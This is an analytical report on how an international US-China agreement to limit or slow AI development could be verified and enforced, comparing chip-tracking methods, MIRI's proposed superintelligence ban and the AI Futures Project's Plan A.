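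Katzke and Futerman treat the danger that a rival will attack a state's bid for AI dominance as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn it into a source of stability. Such stability requires each side to believe that the other will attack a bid for dominance and nothing else. Unless they agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, an ordinary new data centre could look like one, and a failed training run could look like sabotage. A defender of the plan can reply that vague threats have deterred states before, and that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes down rules for it. That is a good reason to discuss the rules, but it does not make an attack easier to contain.

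The proposal also requires both countries to stay vulnerable. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. A similar agreement on AI would leave data centres open to a rival's hackers, but it would also make the models easier to steal. If the leading country tightened its security to slow the spread of the technology, it would weaken its rival's ability to deter it.

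A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fear of mutual destruction will fail to deter either side because the winner of the race would gain so much. Both sides would suffer in a catastrophe but only the winner would get the benefit, so each government would be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival did. A threat to disable a rival's project before launch might still work, but it could also add to the hurry, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to finish sooner or to hide the project.

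Sabotage is easier to threaten against a weaker holdout. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which reporters traced to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. Iran replaced them, and by 2013 it had installed about twice as many as before the attack. In 2015 it accepted limits on its centrifuges in a negotiated agreement that included inspections.

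## How a limit on AI development could be inspected

Inspections like those Iran accepted are rare for the weapons that states depend on most. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman drew on, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why. Two rivals that both halved their forces could keep the same balance of power for half the money. But each would have to see enough of the other's forces to confirm the cuts, and what it saw might also help it win a war.

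After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq wanted to search sites belonging to the security services, which protected Saddam Hussein and were also helping to hide documents about forbidden weapons. American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on these services, and that the results helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons by then, but letting inspectors in could still endanger its security.

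Two states that both want an agreement still cannot make one if detecting cheating would require a dangerous degree of openness. Technology can reduce the openness required. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their missile launchers because each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, without sending anyone into a base.

The trade-off between openness and security is in one respect harsher for AI than for missiles, because someone who copies a model's weights during an inspection leaves with the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict first among the obstacles to inspecting AI, followed by the difficulty of proving a negative. Even a government that shows inspectors every data centre on its list cannot show them that the list is complete. Frontier AI's need for huge numbers of specialised chips helps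 inspectors, which is why a brief from the United Nations (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check.

### Following the chips

The table below lists the main methods. The last column relies mostly on a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington. For physical inspection, it relies on Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

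| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count declared chips and install cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | The size and location of a country's computing power | Usable now, if states let inspectors in |
| Satellites and power data | Where large data centres are | Nothing that the state hands over | Agencies have the tools but need to adapt them to AI |
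| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Meters record power use | Perhaps whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Patterns of activity | Not mature |
| Inspectors re-run samples of logged work | Whether the log is true | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the place that re-runs them | Not mature |
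| Secure processors watch or restrict each chip | What the chip has done | Little if the design is sound, a lot if it has a backdoor | Not mature |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while a developer could spread one training run across many modest buildings. Inspectors would record each chip when it was made or on their first visit, and cameras would then confirm that it stayed in place. An attacker could use the resulting register to find data centres to target with the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

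A state can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups four such methods: satellite images, power monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers. The first two work well for big sites. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Sixteen need about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers, which no satellite would detect. Whistleblowers are the better hope for finding small sites, as defectors were for the Soviet biological weapons programme. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop these methods now, because governments may need a deal before more precise technology is ready.

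A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server receives the chip's reply within five milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. This proof holds only while the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies stays inside the chip.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are being used for. The operator could log every job, and inspectors could re-run a random sample to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart describe this as "compute accounting", since the aim is to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. If a developer had disguised a forbidden run as 300 ordinary jobs, and inspectors re-ran one job in a hundred, the inspectors would have a 95 per cent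 chance of picking at least one of the false entries. But they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Power meters would reveal less, because no code would have to leave the building. Training a model and serving customers load the chips differently, so a meter might distinguish them. Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work against a government trying to disguise its activity. They were more hopeful about limiting connection speeds. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection is enough for sending text answers to customers, but to train a large model together, separate groups of chips have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes. Engineers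 could probably build such limits by slightly modifying existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

A secure processor attached to each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and confirm that they match the declared work, without revealing the work itself. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie consider how rival countries could trust such a device when either might have hidden a backdoor in it. One answer is to send everything through two processors, one made by each side, and to shut the device down if their outputs differ. Each country would then have to trust only its own processor, though both would still need to trust the casing.

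Aarne and Petrie also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. Sampling is useful against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but is little help against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

IFP also describes using an AI system that both sides trust as an inspector. It would read the sensitive records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This would nearly remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. But both governments would have to trust the same AI, and nobody knows how to make an AI reliably trustworthy, which is partly why they would be inspecting each other.

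IFP says that none of these newer technologies is mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It recommends a consortium of government and industry that would build test clusters, pay teams to try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught, and eventually construct a fully verifiable data centre. Until something like that exists, inspectors would have to rely more on physical access, which exposes more information. They would also struggle to enforce a narrow rule, because they could not tell forbidden from permitted research on the same chips. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

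### A ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the stricter of two detailed proposals in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. The coalition would lift the ban once researchers had spent years solving AI safety problems and governments could control misuse.

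The limits on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

- The coalition would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ operations.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

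These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers could keep using both but could not train new models on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

This report's own arithmetic shows how the limits fit together. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, which is close to the best it can do in practice. Sixteen of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break the ban. But 128 chips would reach the limit in three months, so the slow connections in Scher and Thiergart's example would not enforce the ban. A data centre with 100,000 chips would take less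 than three hours. To rule out a single forbidden run, its log would have to account for all but 0.03 per cent of the centre's work over a year. The lower the limit, the more the coalition would depend on inspectors permanently on site, as Scher and colleagues propose for the early years.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that took 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would take 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or that would make the agreement harder to verify. It would exempt specialised work such as self-driving cars.

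A ban on research is much harder to inspect than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. These measures might catch an organised programme, but developing a new idea takes much less equipment than making a bomb or a virus. Interviewing a country's best computer scientists would also reveal a lot to its rival about what they know, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

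Scher and colleagues accept the race argument's claim about holdouts. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or $700,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, so many companies and universities could afford one if they could get the chips.

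The coalition would first deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. If that failed, its members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then use unspecified means to disrupt a project. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against development in other states. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join because the United States and China have so much influence. That is plausible for countries that need foreign chips, but the proposal would still give the United States and China wide discretion to decide when a holdout had become dangerous enough to attack.

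### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI development continue under inspection. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, explains its inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, and expect to find 98.5 per cent of them. They then move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres where each side's auditors can examine the other's work. Companies still own and sell their models. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on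 capability until the pause, when they use their expert-level systems to work on safety. If the safety problems remain unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

Some of the measures in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would make inspection less dangerous to the inspected state. Connections to the whitesites would be so slow that copying a model out of one would take decades. Developers would also make all their AI research public, so the leader would lose its technical lead, but inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal.

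Plan A also assumes somebody will cheat. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and the hidden project has about 500,000. The hidden project could carry out the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI would forbid in about half an hour. But Alexander says it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have hundreds of times as much computing power.

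MIRI's agreement and Plan A treat progress differently because they have different goals. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent any dangerous system from being built, so even a small hidden project could defeat it. Plan A is meant only to keep a hidden project behind the inspected ones, which is easier if the inspected ones keep advancing. During a long pause, their lead shrinks because the hidden project continues.

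As Forethought argued, the inspected chips would also be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that data centres built after the deal would be destroyed if it broke down, so any new race would start with about as much computing power as the world had before the deal. To allow this, each country would put data centres where the other could reach them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

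Friedman objects that such sites would be valuable hostages. In a crisis, or after a false alarm, each government might seize or destroy the other's data centres before it lost its own. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this pressure because submarines can survive a first strike, but these data centres would be vulnerable by design. The objection is strong, though a government that destroyed its rival's computers would expect to lose its own in return.

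### Checking and locking

A device that can report on a chip can also restrict it, for example by blocking any training run above a certain size. Restrictions prevent violations, while checks only reveal them. But Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement that relies only on checks can be more stable, because neither side can build a large lead.

If states only monitor one another, each keeps full use of its chips. When one breaks the rules, the others can resume their own work as soon as they detect it, so the violator's head start lasts no longer than detection takes. If every chip is locked, a state that gets around its own locks can get ahead while the others remain restricted until they agree to lift the locks or find a way around them too.

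In Gan's baseline, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a breakout, and checking raises that chance by letting the others respond quickly. Locks make a breakout harder to begin, but they need inspectors who can detect tampering. If a failed attempt to defeat a lock goes unnoticed and has no consequences, even a one-in-ten chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, provided that success would probably be decisive.

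Locks also raise a question of sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a flaw in the licensing system to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. A government that runs its hospitals and armed forces on AI would be reluctant to accept that risk. But a lock might stop a criminal group, which will never submit to inspection, from misusing chips that it had bought or stolen.

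The advantage of checking depends on a short lead not being decisive. If a few weeks were enough to win, the other states would gain little from being able to restart the same day, and a lock that delayed the first breakout might protect them better. Checking also leaves every country with chips it can immediately use to race, so it makes secret cheating less attractive but does nothing to slow an open collapse of the agreement.

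### Hidden chips and published ideas

Alexander's claim that investigators could trace nearly all existing chips looks optimistic given how many have been smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and more than Plan A's hidden project has. Many smuggled chips are probably running in ordinary commercial data centres that Beijing could declare if it joined an agreement, but the sales records would not show where the chips were.

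Better algorithms would also make hidden chips more useful. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year from 2029 to 2040, training the same system would take about 177,000 times fewer operations. Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms and rely mainly on additional chips. But developers would publish their research, so a hidden project would learn of any discovery as soon as everyone else did.

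A reader made this objection below the AI Futures Project's announcement, and proposed restricting AI research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant argued that if only the two governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do so in secret. Inspectors would by then be looking for a few racks of equipment, and the agreement would survive only if both governments were afraid to use what they knew.

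No inspection method in any of these proposals deals well with that case. MIRI's research ban is at least meant to prevent the discovery, though it would greatly restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI that needed far less computing would defeat their agreement. How long any inspected limit could last therefore depends on how far the computing needed for AI can fall, which nobody knows.

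### Powers and politics

Critics of MIRI's proposal fear that it would give governments the means to oppress people. A state that concentrates all large computers in monitored buildings and tracks AI researchers could use both powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think having no agreement would be worse, because a private company might then build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That reply works only if superintelligence is coming soon and its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either has more reason to worry about surveillance that might last for decades. Still, a rule about clusters worth $500,000 would affect far fewer people than Bostrom's collars with cameras.

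Inspection also cannot remove the need for trust between governments. Alexander describes Plan A as "trustless", meaning that a country would benefit even if its rival tried its hardest to cheat. Friedman replies that each side would still have to trust the original declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology is only one to two years away, but Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of it as not started or not on track.

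Even perfect inspections would not settle what the United States and China should agree to. Plan A lets Chinese companies catch up, which gives China a reason to sign and the United States a reason to refuse. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Friedman suspects that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

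Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. There has been some movement since MIRI published its draft. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. But the poll does not show that people who want slower development would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

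Supporters and critics agree more about how to begin. Friedman favours narrow obligations, limited inspections of declared civilian sites and concessions that either side can reverse. A staged version of MIRI's proposal starts with measures to build confidence, and IFP wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. Much of the technical work does not require a partner. The American government could pay for test clusters and prototypes without losing ground in the race, whether or not China did the same.
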